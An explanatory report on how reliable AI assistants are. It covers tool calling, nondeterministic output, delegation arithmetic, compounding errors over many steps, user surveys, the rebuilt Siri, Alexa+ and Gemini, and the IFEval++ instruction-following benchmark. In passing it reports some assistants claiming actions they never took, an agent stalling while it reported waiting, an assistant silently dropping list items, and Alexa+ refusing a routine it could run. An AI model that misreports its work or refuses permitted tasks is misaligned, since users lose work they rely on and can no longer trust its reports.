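# Reliable and unreliable AI assistants: following instructions, inventing answers and exposing personal data

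## What people expect of an assistant, and where their data goes

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or acts on them. People ask assistants to set a timer, summarize a long message from a landlord or find a free hour for a dentist appointment. Older voice assistants matched speech against commands that programmers had written in advance. Newer ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They can handle requests that no programmer foresaw, which also means that nobody can list in advance everything they will do.

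The provider is the company that runs the model and receives the user's text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the largest. Engineers call an assistant an agent when it carries out several steps by itself, using tools such as mail, files or a browser. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and keeps track of the work.

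An assistant can fail at a chore by presenting a false statement as fact, which researchers call hallucination. For example, its summary of a landlord's message might mention a rent increase when the message contained none. It can also take a wrong action, such as deleting a thread it should have filed. Either way, the user has to share personal data before finding out whether the help is any good, because a model cannot summarise a message it has not received.

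### From a request to an action

A language model only produces output. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." If someone says "set a timer for ten minutes", the app sends those words to the provider with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model then produces either a reply in prose or a tool call, which is a structured command such as "create timer, 10 minutes". Ordinary software reads the command and starts the timer.

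Usually the app sends the text to the model again. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide from the maker of ChatGPT, uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The app offers the model a weather tool, the model returns a call with "Paris" filled in as the location, and the app's own code looks up the temperature. The app then sends the tool's description, the question, the call and the result back to the model, which writes that it is 25 degrees in Paris. An agent repeats this round as long as the model keeps producing tool calls. Tidying an inbox might take forty rounds, as the agent lists the messages, opens one, files it and opens the next.

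The software that runs a tool call executes the call as written, even if the call is wrong. OpenAI offers a strict mode that forces every call into the correct form, so a calendar entry will have a date in the date field, but no rule about form can ensure that it is the date the user meant. The model also writes its closing message separately. It normally bases that message on the result the tool returned, but nothing in the mechanism ensures this, and a model can write that it has emailed Bob when no email was sent.

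### Why the same request can turn out differently

A user who gives an assistant the same instruction twice may get two different results, mostly by design. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so the same request should produce the same text every time.

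In practice, the same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reported a test in which researchers gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

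The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers changes the rounding. Adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number gives 0, but subtracting the enormous number from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A provider's server processes many people's requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last decimals is enough to change which one the model outputs. One person's answer therefore depends very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered and got 1,000 identical texts, but a test load on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

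The size of the effect varies from model to model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when prompts were repeated exactly at temperature 0, two small, older models produced a distinct text in about 24% and 9% of runs. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run did. Answers can also change more slowly because, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, a company may release a new version of a model under the old name. Even a perfectly repeatable system would then answer differently from one month to the next.

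Much of this variation is harmless, since Queens is in New York City, but it matters when the token that changes is in a tool call and decides between "archive" and "delete". A single successful trial is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can do a job. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that an average over many tasks does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same few tasks from one that fails at random just as often, although a user can learn to work around the predictable agent. Researchers therefore use stricter measures such as pass^k, the share of tasks on which a system succeeds in all of k attempts.

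### The path of the data

When someone sends a request to an assistant, their phone or laptop may keep the typed words or voice recording in the app's local history, and may also copy them to a backup. Anyone who can unlock the device can read or play them.

The request next goes through the app, which may come from a different company than the model. A small company that sells a mail assistant may rent its model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The request then often passes through the small company's own servers, where it can end up in logs that its staff can open. With ChatGPT or Claude, the same company runs the app and the model, so no separate app company handles the request.

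Encryption protects the text on its way to the provider, but ordinarily that protection ends at the provider's server, because the model needs readable text. In the loop that Anthropic describes, each new request contains the original messages, the model's response and whatever the tool returned. So a request as short as "summarise my unread mail" can send forty emails to the provider, including text written by people who never agreed to this. OpenAI's guide also includes a variant in which the app sends only the new tool result and an identifier for the previous response. This saves bandwidth, and it works because OpenAI has stored the earlier part of the conversation.

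A provider can later read what it stores, within its own retention rules and the law, and it can use a model to do the reading. Anthropic describes a research tool, Anthropic Insights, in which the company's model, Claude, reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as what task the user was working on. Software then tallies the answers or groups them by similarity. Anthropic reports that in a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The company designed the tool to protect privacy, and a tally of tasks reveals little about any one person. But the pilot shows that a conversation can be analyzed months after the user has closed the window.

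Finally, the provider may pass data to subcontractors. It may rent computers from a cloud company, send a search query written by the model to an outside search engine, or hire a firm to review flagged conversations. Each of these companies may receive part of the original request and keep its own copy. Where the data goes also depends on the assistant's tools, because some run in the app and others on the provider's machines. Anthropic, for example, runs web search on its own infrastructure before the app receives any reply. Users cannot tell from the screen which of these things happened.

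### Why almost right is not enough

People accept this exposure because they expect to save effort, and delegation saves effort only if they need not check the result. A little arithmetic shows how demanding that is. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that handing a task to an assistant saves 5 minutes each time, and that an error costs 60 minutes to put right: the appointment went into the wrong week and someone crossed town for nothing. If the assistant succeeds with probability p, the average gain in minutes is

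5 − 60 × (1 − p),

which is zero when p is 1 − 5/60, or 91.7%. Below that rate, unchecked delegation loses time. (If the 5 minutes count as saved only when the task succeeds, the figure is 92.3%.) If an error costs 600 minutes, say a missed flight, break-even rises to 99.2%. The size of the worst plausible mistake sets the standard, and the size of the chore hardly enters into it. This is why a success rate that would earn a student top marks can make an assistant useless for booking travel.

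Checking an assistant's work limits the harm from errors but uses up some of the time the assistant saves. Suppose a job takes 5 minutes by hand and a 2-minute check catches every error, so that after a failure the user only has to do the job by hand. If an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes, checking is better than not checking until the assistant is right about 96.4% of the time. If it wastes 600 minutes, that threshold rises to about 99.7%. Below the threshold, the user saves at most 3 of the 5 minutes, and a check that takes as long as the job saves no time at all.

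Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, treat the same choice more formally. In their model a worker decides how often to delegate and how hard to check. Let the worker succeed at a task with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a, and let φ be the chance that the worker's check detects an AI error, after which the worker redoes the task. Full delegation then succeeds with probability

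p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w.

In the paper's illustrative example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Delegating without any check therefore lowers success from 75% to 65%, while a perfect check raises it to about 91%. The worker has to catch about 38% of the AI's errors to get back to 75%. Because the worker's gain rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work delegated, the best choice is nearly always all or nothing. A tiny difference in how well someone checks can therefore switch them from doing everything by hand to delegating everything and checking it. For someone so poor at checking that it isn't worth the effort, a slightly better AI can cause a switch from doing everything by hand to delegating everything unchecked. Huang and colleagues have employees in mind, whose employer bears part of the loss from a mistake. Something similar happens in private life.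 When an assistant sends a friend the wrong time, the friend is the one left waiting, so the sender has less reason to check than the two of them together would want.

People would not need to check everything an assistant does if its mistakes were easy to pick out. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for 16 agent systems on 750 medical-record audits. In each audit, the agent answered a question such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan, and a policy then decided whether to accept the answer or pass it to a clinician. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a modest target of 76%, less than four points higher, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. The accuracy scores alone did not show which system would need more review.

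### Errors over many steps

Setting a timer takes one step, but moving a meeting takes several. The assistant has to find the meeting, check who is coming, look for a free hour, change the entry and write to everyone. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, then a task of N steps succeeds with probability p^N. At 95% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time.

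| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

To get all twenty steps of a task right 99% of the time, an agent needs 99.95% accuracy per step, or one error in two thousand. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the same formula to give the length of task that an agent completes with success rate s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its accuracy per step. At 99% per step, an agent's chance of completing the task falls below even at 69 steps; at 99.9%, it does so at 693. When the error rate is already low, halving it doubles the length of task that someone can hand over, so progress that looks trivial on short tests can matter a great deal in use.

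Real errors are not independent, though. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number attached, and having them keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, answering without written-out reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy dropped further when the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. A model that continues a text full of mistakes tends to add more. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, and the best of them in 2025 got through more than 2,100 steps.

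Wang and colleagues describe a case of dependent errors. An agent in a simulated software firm had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each step made some sense given the one before. In 95 failed runs that the study examined, the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of these runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and a sample of only failures can't be used to estimate how often agents succeed, but the pattern fits the experiment with the running totals.

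But an agent that can recover from errors is more likely to complete a long task. Wang and colleagues give a toy calculation in which an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming an irreversible failure. Without recovery, about one run in ten survives a hundred steps. If the agent has a 25% chance at each step of noticing and repairing an error, six in ten survive. Engineers can also split a job into very small pieces and check each one separately. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that this can work over a million steps on a suitable task. Managing an inbox is less suitable, because nobody knows in advance what the pieces are. Most developers are cautious. In a study of 86 deployed systems that Wang and colleagues cite, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

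### What users and the public say they fear

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. This included hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and the burden of checking, which in the company's words can end up "defeating the purpose". Half of those interviewed praised the time AI saved them, while nearly a fifth feared losing time to it, partly through checking. Surveillance and privacy came up less often, at 13.1%.

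The method deserves some caution. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, using set questions and improvised follow-ups, and Claude also sorted the answers into categories. Anthropic had earlier tried the interviewer on 1,250 professionals. The respondents chose to take part and already found Claude useful enough to keep using it, so people who had given up on AI because of its errors, or avoided it over privacy, are largely missing. One answer could count under several headings, and respondents raised 2.3 concerns on average, so the most cited concern is not necessarily the most feared. Anthropic notes that worry about jobs predicted a person's overall view of AI better than any other concern. Some of the sorting also looks imprecise. One American complained that an assistant which is often wrong while sounding sure imposes a permanent "fact-check tax", and the company lists this remark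 under misinformation, though most readers would have put it under unreliability.

Americans gave a different answer at almost the same time. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, with results weighted to match the population. The most common worry was job loss (64%), followed by dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%).

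Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The interviewer asked people an open question about how AI could develop in ways that went against their values, and counted whatever concerns they raised. YouGov showed people a list of 20 harms and counted anyone at least somewhat worried about each, which raises every figure and excludes any answer not on the list. The harms Anthropic names in its account of the results include crime, surveillance and AI "going rogue", but not ordinary mistakes in everyday use.

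Experience probably accounts for much of the rest. People have to use an assistant before it can fail them, and 79% of the interviewed users who said unreliability got in the way of good decisions had experienced the problem themselves. Their concern about losing work to AI was mostly about the future, as 18% raised it and only 4% had seen it happen. In the American survey, too, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. Familiarity does not always reduce worry, though. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that the interviewed users whose work had sped up the most were more worried about losing it.

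## Siri, Alexa and Gemini: voice assistants rebuilt on language models

Many people's first AI assistant was Siri on an iPhone or Alexa on a kitchen speaker. Apple launched Siri in 2011, and Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant followed within five years. All three used a design that predates today's language models. Since 2025 their makers have rebuilt them on these models, as Siri AI, Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. The new versions can interpret far more requests, but some users say they are slower or less reliable at the few jobs the old ones did well, such as starting timers and switching on lights.

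### One command in two designs

In the older design, an assistant handles "set a timer for ten minutes" in four steps. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. The assistant then matches the text to one item on a fixed list of intents, the jobs its programmers prepared it for, in this case "set timer". Next, it fills in the intent's slots, which are blanks that need a value. Here, it puts "10 minutes" in the duration slot. Finally, ordinary code starts the timer and plays a confirmation that a programmer wrote in advance.

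The assistant may mistake "fifteen" for "fifty", or choose the wrong intent and play a song about time. If no intent on the list fits, it can't carry out the request, and Siri often showed web links instead. But the same text normally leads to the same action, so users can learn which phrases work and stick to them. Because the confirmation is part of the timer code, the assistant also rarely announces a timer that it did not set.

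But most of what people say isn't on the list. In 2018 the investment firm Loup Ventures asked Siri 800 questions on a phone. Siri understood 99% of them and answered 78.5% correctly, up from 66.1% in April 2017 (MacRumors, 2018). Most of the errors therefore arose after Siri had recognized the words. Siri was particularly weak at follow-up questions. Tom's Guide's *Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT* cites a former Siri researcher, who says Siri lost track of conversations because its design came from an earlier era of AI, not necessarily because it misheard.

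In the newer design, a language model receives the user's words, a list of actions that apps offer, and usually some context, such as earlier requests or the contents of the screen. It then writes a tool call, such as "create timer, 10 minutes", which the phone executes. The user's exact wording matters much less. "Ten minutes for the pasta and four for the eggs" needs two calls. MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, a July 2026 column on the test version, reports that Siri AI could often set several timers from one command. A tester for Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked which other alarms were close to it. Siri listed 7:33 and 7:36, and the tester was able to turn those on as well without repeating the times.

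The newer design can still mishear, and it can fail in ways the older one could not. The model might create a reminder instead of a timer, set only one of two timers, or say that a timer is running when none was set. It can also carry out a request one day and refuse it the next. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the blogger podfeet (2026) describes asking Siri AI to send Telegram messages during long walks. It usually sends them, but lately it has sometimes replied that it can't.

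The same trade-off applies to controlling lights. When told to "turn off the kitchen light", the older assistant looks for a device with that name. If the owner named it "kitchen lamp", the command may fail, and will keep failing until someone renames the lamp. A language model can work out that the lamp and the light are the same thing, and it can also act on "it's too bright in here". But to act on that second request, it has to guess which room the speaker is in and whether to dim the lights or switch them off.

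A wrong answer can also be harder to spot than a refusal. According to 9to5Mac, John Gruber, who writes about Apple, compared the old Siri with an interim version that could call on ChatGPT, before Siri AI existed. The old Siri fell back on web links, which led to the right answer. The interim version gave a plausible wrong answer, and a different one each of the four times Gruber asked.

At launch, Siri AI combined the two designs. According to MacStories' *Posts tagged with "Siri AI"*, it took free-form requests only in areas such as calendar, reminders and messages, for which Apple had defined fixed templates called schemas. An app that fitted no schema could respond only to a set phrase containing the app's name. Such limits make an assistant less useful but restrict the damage it can do. In a review included in the round-up *Siri AI Beta* (2026), Benjamin Mayo notes that Siri AI cannot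 operate the screen by itself. When asked for something outside its library of actions, it says it can't do that and often lists the steps for doing it by hand. Mayo contrasts this with agents such as Claude and Codex on a Mac, which will move the mouse and run commands until the job is done.

### The two-year delay

In June 2024 Apple announced a Siri that would draw on a user's personal information, recognize what was on the screen and take actions inside apps. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said a year later in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* that Apple had a first version working when it announced the features. The company had expected to release it by December or, failing that, the following spring. Apple advertised the features on television and used them to sell the iPhone 16 before it had a finished product, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reassures Siri Team Members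 Feeling Disappointed and Embarrassed*.

In March 2025 Apple postponed the Siri features. Bloomberg obtained details of an internal meeting at which Robby Walker, a senior director, explained the decision to the Siri team. Willison, in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes that the features worked properly "two-thirds to 80%" of the time, or failed on two to three requests in ten. MacRumors reports 60 to 80%. Neither Willison nor MacRumors explains which requests Apple tested or what it counted as working, so the figure is only a rough guide.

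Even the upper end of that range is low for important tasks. In the earlier example, handing over a task saves 5 minutes and an error wastes 60. The user then loses an average of 7 minutes per task at 80% success, and 15 minutes at two-thirds. Willison calls features that fail this often unacceptable in a consumer product, and suspects that small models running on the phone were part of the problem.

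Federighi said in June 2025 that Apple had been working on two architectures, V1 and V2. It built the 2024 demonstrations on V1, then spent months extending it to more app actions and improving its search. The results got better but stayed below what Apple thought customers would accept, and the company concluded that more time would not fix this. It switched to V2 that spring and declined to give a release date. Federighi gave no figures for quality, but his account suggests that V1's failures came from its basic design.

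According to Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?*, the delay also led Apple to settle a class-action lawsuit over its marketing of features that had not arrived.

### Siri AI after its launch

Siri AI arrived with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026. Apple (2026) described it as a beta in English that could search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about the screen and take actions across apps. Owners had to join a waitlist, and MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) notes that the feature needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, although iOS 27 ran on the iPhone 11.

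The technology writer David Pogue put 125 requests to the finished version of Siri in launch week. They ranged from "What's my driver's license number?", which Walker had demonstrated to the Siri team in March 2025, to "What are people waiting on me for?" Pogue (2026), in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, calls the result "so much better than you think". Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agrees that it works well and notes "some surprising successes and a few failures" in Pogue's results. The failures appeared to come mainly from missing connections with other apps, including Apple's own Health app.

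This is strong evidence that Siri AI can do many things, but weaker evidence that it does them dependably. Even if all 125 requests had succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.4%, or about one request in forty, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. Testing a wide range of requests also doesn't show whether any one of them would work every morning for a month.

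Pogue's follow-up logs one busy day, which Pogue chose because it showed Siri's potential. Siri AI gave the time of a flight, found a hotel membership number while people waited in line, and identified a restaurant from old photos. It also reported that it could find no photo of Pogue with Tim Cook, though one existed. When asked for the closest food, it gave directions to a vending machine. The distance was correct, but the answer was useless because the machine was inside a locked federal building. A test of whether the right command ran would miss this kind of mistake.

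Other reviewers had found more problems in the summer's test versions. The July column in MacStories called inconsistency the biggest problem. A spoken question would produce an error message, and the same question typed a few seconds later would work. Siri AI said that a note contained no links when it did. It asked for permission to copy a screenshot to the clipboard, then said it could not. When asked for overdue reminders, it left some out, apologized when corrected, and left some out again. But Mayo, in *The New Siri AI*, called the summer software "reliably intelligent" despite its glitches. A tester for Cult of Mac also repeated Apple's three biggest keynote demonstrations with personal data and found that nearly all of them worked.

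Federico Viticci, who wrote the MacStories column, was more positive by September. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) calls Siri AI "a breath of fresh air", though he judges its models inferior to the competition. Its advantages come from being on the phone, where it is always at hand and can draw on the user's personal information and act in the user's apps. This also gives it access to an unusual amount of private material. To find a hotel number on request, it must already have read the notes and emails that might contain it. According to Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, Siri AI can take several days to index a phone's contents, though users can exclude individual apps. Some requests go to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to keep what they process hidden even from its own staff.

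### Complaints about timers, lists and lights

The complaints since the launch are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to write, so they cannot show how often Siri AI fails. But several concern the simplest requests, which the old Siri handled well.

The blogger davep (2026) mostly uses Siri on a watch to set timers and reminders. He reports in *Siri is broken* that the older version, which handled speech on the watch itself, responded almost instantly. Ten days after the launch, the new version failed more often than it worked, and took about 20 seconds when it did work. Setting a timer by hand is faster than that, so even a correct result saves no time. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, praises the new version highly but says that pausing audio now takes several seconds. At the end of October, podfeet was waiting 5 to 10 seconds for a garage door command to go through. But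 Engadget praised the test version as a quick way to manage timers and alarms, so the slowness may depend on the device or the connection.

Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, collected complaints from the forum Reddit in November. One user in a grocery store had Siri AI cross some items off a shopping list, then asked it to read out the rest. At home the user found that it had skipped part of the list, and it gave the same incomplete answer in repeated tests. Others said it failed to turn on lights or did not register commands in certain accents.

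The shopping list is the more worrying case, though a light that stays off is more irritating. Anyone can see that a light is off and try again, but a list with three items missing sounds just like a complete one. As a rough example, suppose that a spoken timer saves 10 seconds compared with tapping the screen. If a failure is obvious and wastes 20 seconds, the assistant needs to work only half the time to be worth using. If the user walks away from the stove believing that the timer is running, and loses half an hour's cooking, it needs to work 99.4% of the time. Viticci's overdue reminders failed in the same way as the shopping list four months earlier. Two reports are too few to establish a failure rate, but they make a single misheard word an unlikely explanation.

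Some apparent failures may be privacy rules. Stinson reports complaints on Reddit that Siri AI would not read messages unless the user unlocked the phone, and podfeet sometimes has to unlock one to create a reminder. If a locked phone read out messages, anyone who picked it up could hear them. Podfeet objects to the lack of any pattern, since the same request usually works and an unlocked watch is always present. Complaints about having to unlock the phone predate Siri AI. A reader's comment below the March 2025 MacRumors report already listed it as one of Siri's two worst faults.

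In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, Persaud (2026) reports that Siri AI sometimes goes silent after a request, and that the iPhone often answers when the user is speaking to the watch. The wrong device also answered before the new version, so not every failure since September was caused by the language model. Persaud found Google's Gemini better at choosing the right device.

Stinson explains that people who preferred the old version can restore it by turning Siri off in the phone's settings, turning it on again and selecting Siri Classic. They then lose the personal search and the longer conversations.

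Apple has continued to change the new version, which was still in beta in November. The iOS 27.2 update added five languages and improved Siri AI's memory of preferences and earlier conversations. According to MacStories, iOS 27.3, now in testing, will let developers offer up to 40 actions per app as tools, and Siri's model will choose among them without a schema or a set phrase. Apple is also adding "skills", which are written instructions for longer jobs and can chain up to 32 tool calls. If each call succeeded 99% of the time, a full chain would succeed about 72% of the time. Apple told developers that schemas are still the surest way to get a response, because it has already made them work. Tools and skills should reach the public in spring 2027.

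### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Amazon and Google released their rebuilt assistants earlier and aimed them at the home. Both companies said they had started again from the ground up with language models, according to Briefly's *The problems with AI in the smart home*. Amazon promised that Alexa+ would combine information about a home's devices with hundreds of APIs, the interfaces through which one program gives commands to another. According to Strata-gee, both companies told Brian Chen, a reviewer at the New York Times, that their assistants would make a smart home easier to live in, but he was skeptical.

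One of the best-known failures involved a coffee machine belonging to Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart home products for The Verge. A spoken command to Alexa started the machine by running a routine, a saved sequence of actions. After the upgrade to Alexa+, the assistant kept responding that it couldn't make coffee, although the routine still existed and the machine still worked. Briefly's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025) quotes Tuohy's complaint that the assistant gave "a different excuse almost every time". A likely explanation is that the old Alexa matched a phrase to the routine, while the new one first has to interpret the request and determine whether it can fulfil it, which can produce different results each time.

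Tangermann, writing about an early test by Tuohy, quotes the objection that language models are not built to be predictable, whereas "what you want when controlling your home is predictability". The objection is sound for fixed commands, but a company can send "make coffee" straight to the saved routine and use the model only when no routine matches. Tuohy also blamed weak hardware and shallow integration with the home's devices, and Amazon could improve both without making the model more predictable.

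Complaints continued in August 2026. Cohen (2026), in *One Year In, Your AI Voice Assistant Still Can't Do Its Job*, reports that Consumer Reports found Alexa+ device controls still buggy and its app slower than three rivals. On The Verge's podcast, Tuohy and Nilay Patel said that Gemini for Home felt slower than Google Assistant and often could not control devices it should have known about. They suspected that it still passed commands to the old Google Assistant software, in which case either system could misread a request. Cohen's article is a second-hand summary with the byline "Forkast mind", which appears to mean an AI writer, so its details need some caution.

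The article explains Amazon's price changes more clearly than any changes in reliability. Alexa+ began as a premium service tied to the Prime subscription, and in August Amazon made it free on all Fire TV devices. This makes the assistant easier to try but doesn't fix failures such as lights that don't respond.

The old assistants are also an imperfect standard of comparison. SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* describes people pleading with their speakers to turn on the bedroom lights long before Gemini arrived, and says that each added device seemed to cause new problems. To find out whether the rebuilt versions are worse, someone would have to give the old and new assistants the same household commands in the same home many times. Loup Ventures' 800-question test came closer to this than the reviews of 2025 and 2026 do, but it was done on phones, and the firm warned against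 comparing its phone results with its smart speaker results.

### Shipping early or waiting

Walker argued for waiting because Apple should give people "something they can really count on", even though competitors might have released such features "in this state or worse". The strongest support for this argument comes from people who like the new Siri. Snell struggles to remember to use it after years of learning not to. Christoffel had relied on the old one only for reminders, timers, music and messages sent while driving (*Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, 2026). Heer expects people to need time to get over fifteen years of distrust. An unreliable release can therefore keep people from using an assistant even after its faults are fixed.

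The argument for shipping early is that some faults appear only in use. podfeet reported that opening an old Siri conversation sometimes brought up another app's windows, and the fault disappeared with macOS 27.2. Waiting also deprives people of help with tasks where errors do little harm. If Siri finds a driver's license number four times out of five and otherwise says that it can't, the user loses a few seconds on the failed attempt but is better off overall.

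The value of releasing an assistant early depends largely on whether use can help to fix its faults. According to Federighi, V1's faults were not of this kind, so users who received it in 2025 would have been testing a design that Apple was about to abandon. Complaints about Alexa+ have persisted, which suggests that some of its faults are also more than early bugs. The case for early release is stronger when the new assistant is optional and its failures are easy to see. Siri AI only partly meets these conditions. Users can go back to Siri Classic, but they may not notice that items are missing from a shopping list and so see no reason to switch.

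Apple did not follow its own argument consistently. It held back the software but not the advertising, and what it released after two years was still a beta. The blogger davep, who had bought an iPhone 16 Pro for the promised features, was annoyed by the delay but preferred it to a bad release. After the upgrade, davep could no longer set timers quickly. Apple already separates such requests from harder ones in its daily limits, which start with iOS 27.3. According to MacStories, people who use up their allowance will have "advanced requests" paused but will still be able to set a three-minute timer.

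## IFEval++: the same instruction in slightly different words

Reviewers of Siri AI mostly tried a request once or a few times and judged the result themselves. Researchers who study instruction following, meaning whether a model does what a request specifies, need thousands of trials, so they use a program to mark the replies. Most of their tests ask for a short text that obeys some rule, rather than for a timer or a change to the lights, because a program can easily check the rule.

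### Checking instructions by program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known of these tests. Each of its 541 prompts contains at least one of 25 kinds of constraint that code can check, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a fixed number of bullet points. The test leaves out instructions such as "write with a funny tone", because two readers may disagree about whether a response follows them.

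One IFEval prompt is a request for a blog post about getting a good night's sleep, "with at least 400 words". IFEval stores two values with this prompt, the relation "at least" and the number 400. A short program counts the words in the model's reply and passes it if there are 400 or more. The program does not check whether the advice is good or whether the post is about sleep.

If a model has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, an exact comparison fails because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore also calculate a loose score, for which the program tries removing formatting marks and the first or last line. This can let through replies that broke a rule, such as one that meets its word limit only after a line is removed. On the strict score, which requires a reply to satisfy every constraint in its prompt, GPT-4 passed 76.9% of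 the prompts in 2023 and GPT-5 passed 95.9% two years later, which left little room for improvement.

### Ten versions of one request

A model that writes 400 words on request might still fail if the user asks for 450. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in a pilot experiment for *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They took 48 IFEval prompts that ask for a certain word count, changed the number from 50 to 800 in steps of 10, and combined each number with "at least", "at most" and "around". They gave the resulting 10,944 prompts to Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many replies fail, although the second limit is easier to meet. The model had most trouble with "around". The larger Qwen3-32B was also unstable.

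For the main experiment, Dong and colleagues had a language model write nine "cousin prompts" for each of the 541 originals:

- Three cousins reword the request but keep its requirements.
- Three add another formatting rule, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The program ignores this rule when it marks the reply, so it serves only as a distraction.
- Three change a requirement, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". If the requirement has no adjustable value, they change the task instead.

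IFEval++ has 541 sets of ten prompts. Dong and colleagues published it at ACL, a major conference on language technology, in July 2026.

A language model can write faulty test prompts, for example by combining two rules that no reply could satisfy together. Dong and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check each new prompt alongside the code that would mark the replies, and kept only the prompts that passed. To test this checker, they planted errors in 3,000 prompts, and it flagged 2,997 of them. They also repaired dozens of prompts in the original IFEval, including one that required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to avoid commas.

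The checking matters because one bad prompt spoils its whole set. If 1% of the prompts were impossible and spread randomly across the sets, nearly 10% of the sets would be impossible.

The measure is called reliable@k. A set of k cousin prompts scores 1 if the model passes all of them and 0 otherwise, and reliable@k is the average score over all sets. Suppose a model answers ten sets of ten prompts and fails five of the hundred, so its accuracy is 95%. If all five failures are in one set, its reliable@10 is 90%, but if they are in five different sets, it is 50%.

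Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open, and all of them did worse on this measure. GPT-5 did best, passing all ten versions in 78.4% of sets, a relative drop of 18.3% from its score on the originals. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, falling from 58.0% to 22.2%. Models did not always rank the same on both measures. For example, Google's Gemma-3-IT-27B was 17th among the open models on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10.

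The loss also varied widely with the kind of rule. Across six strong models, it averaged 3.1 percentage points for prompts that required a title and 41.0 points for those that required a reply entirely in capitals. On word counts, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0%, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

An app's hidden instructions can also make a model less reliable. When Dong and colleagues gave models a description of the user, such as a finance manager interested in inventory accounting, some descriptions lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. Telling a model that it was highly skilled at following instructions did not help.

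### Inconsistent models or harder requests?

These drops are evidence that models are inconsistent only for the reworded cousins, which keep the job the same and change just the wording. For the cousins with changed requirements, Dong and colleagues told the language model that wrote them to make the constraints "more challenging" than the originals and "increasingly difficult". A post of around 450 words, for example, is harder to write than one of at least 400, because it can be too long as well as too short.

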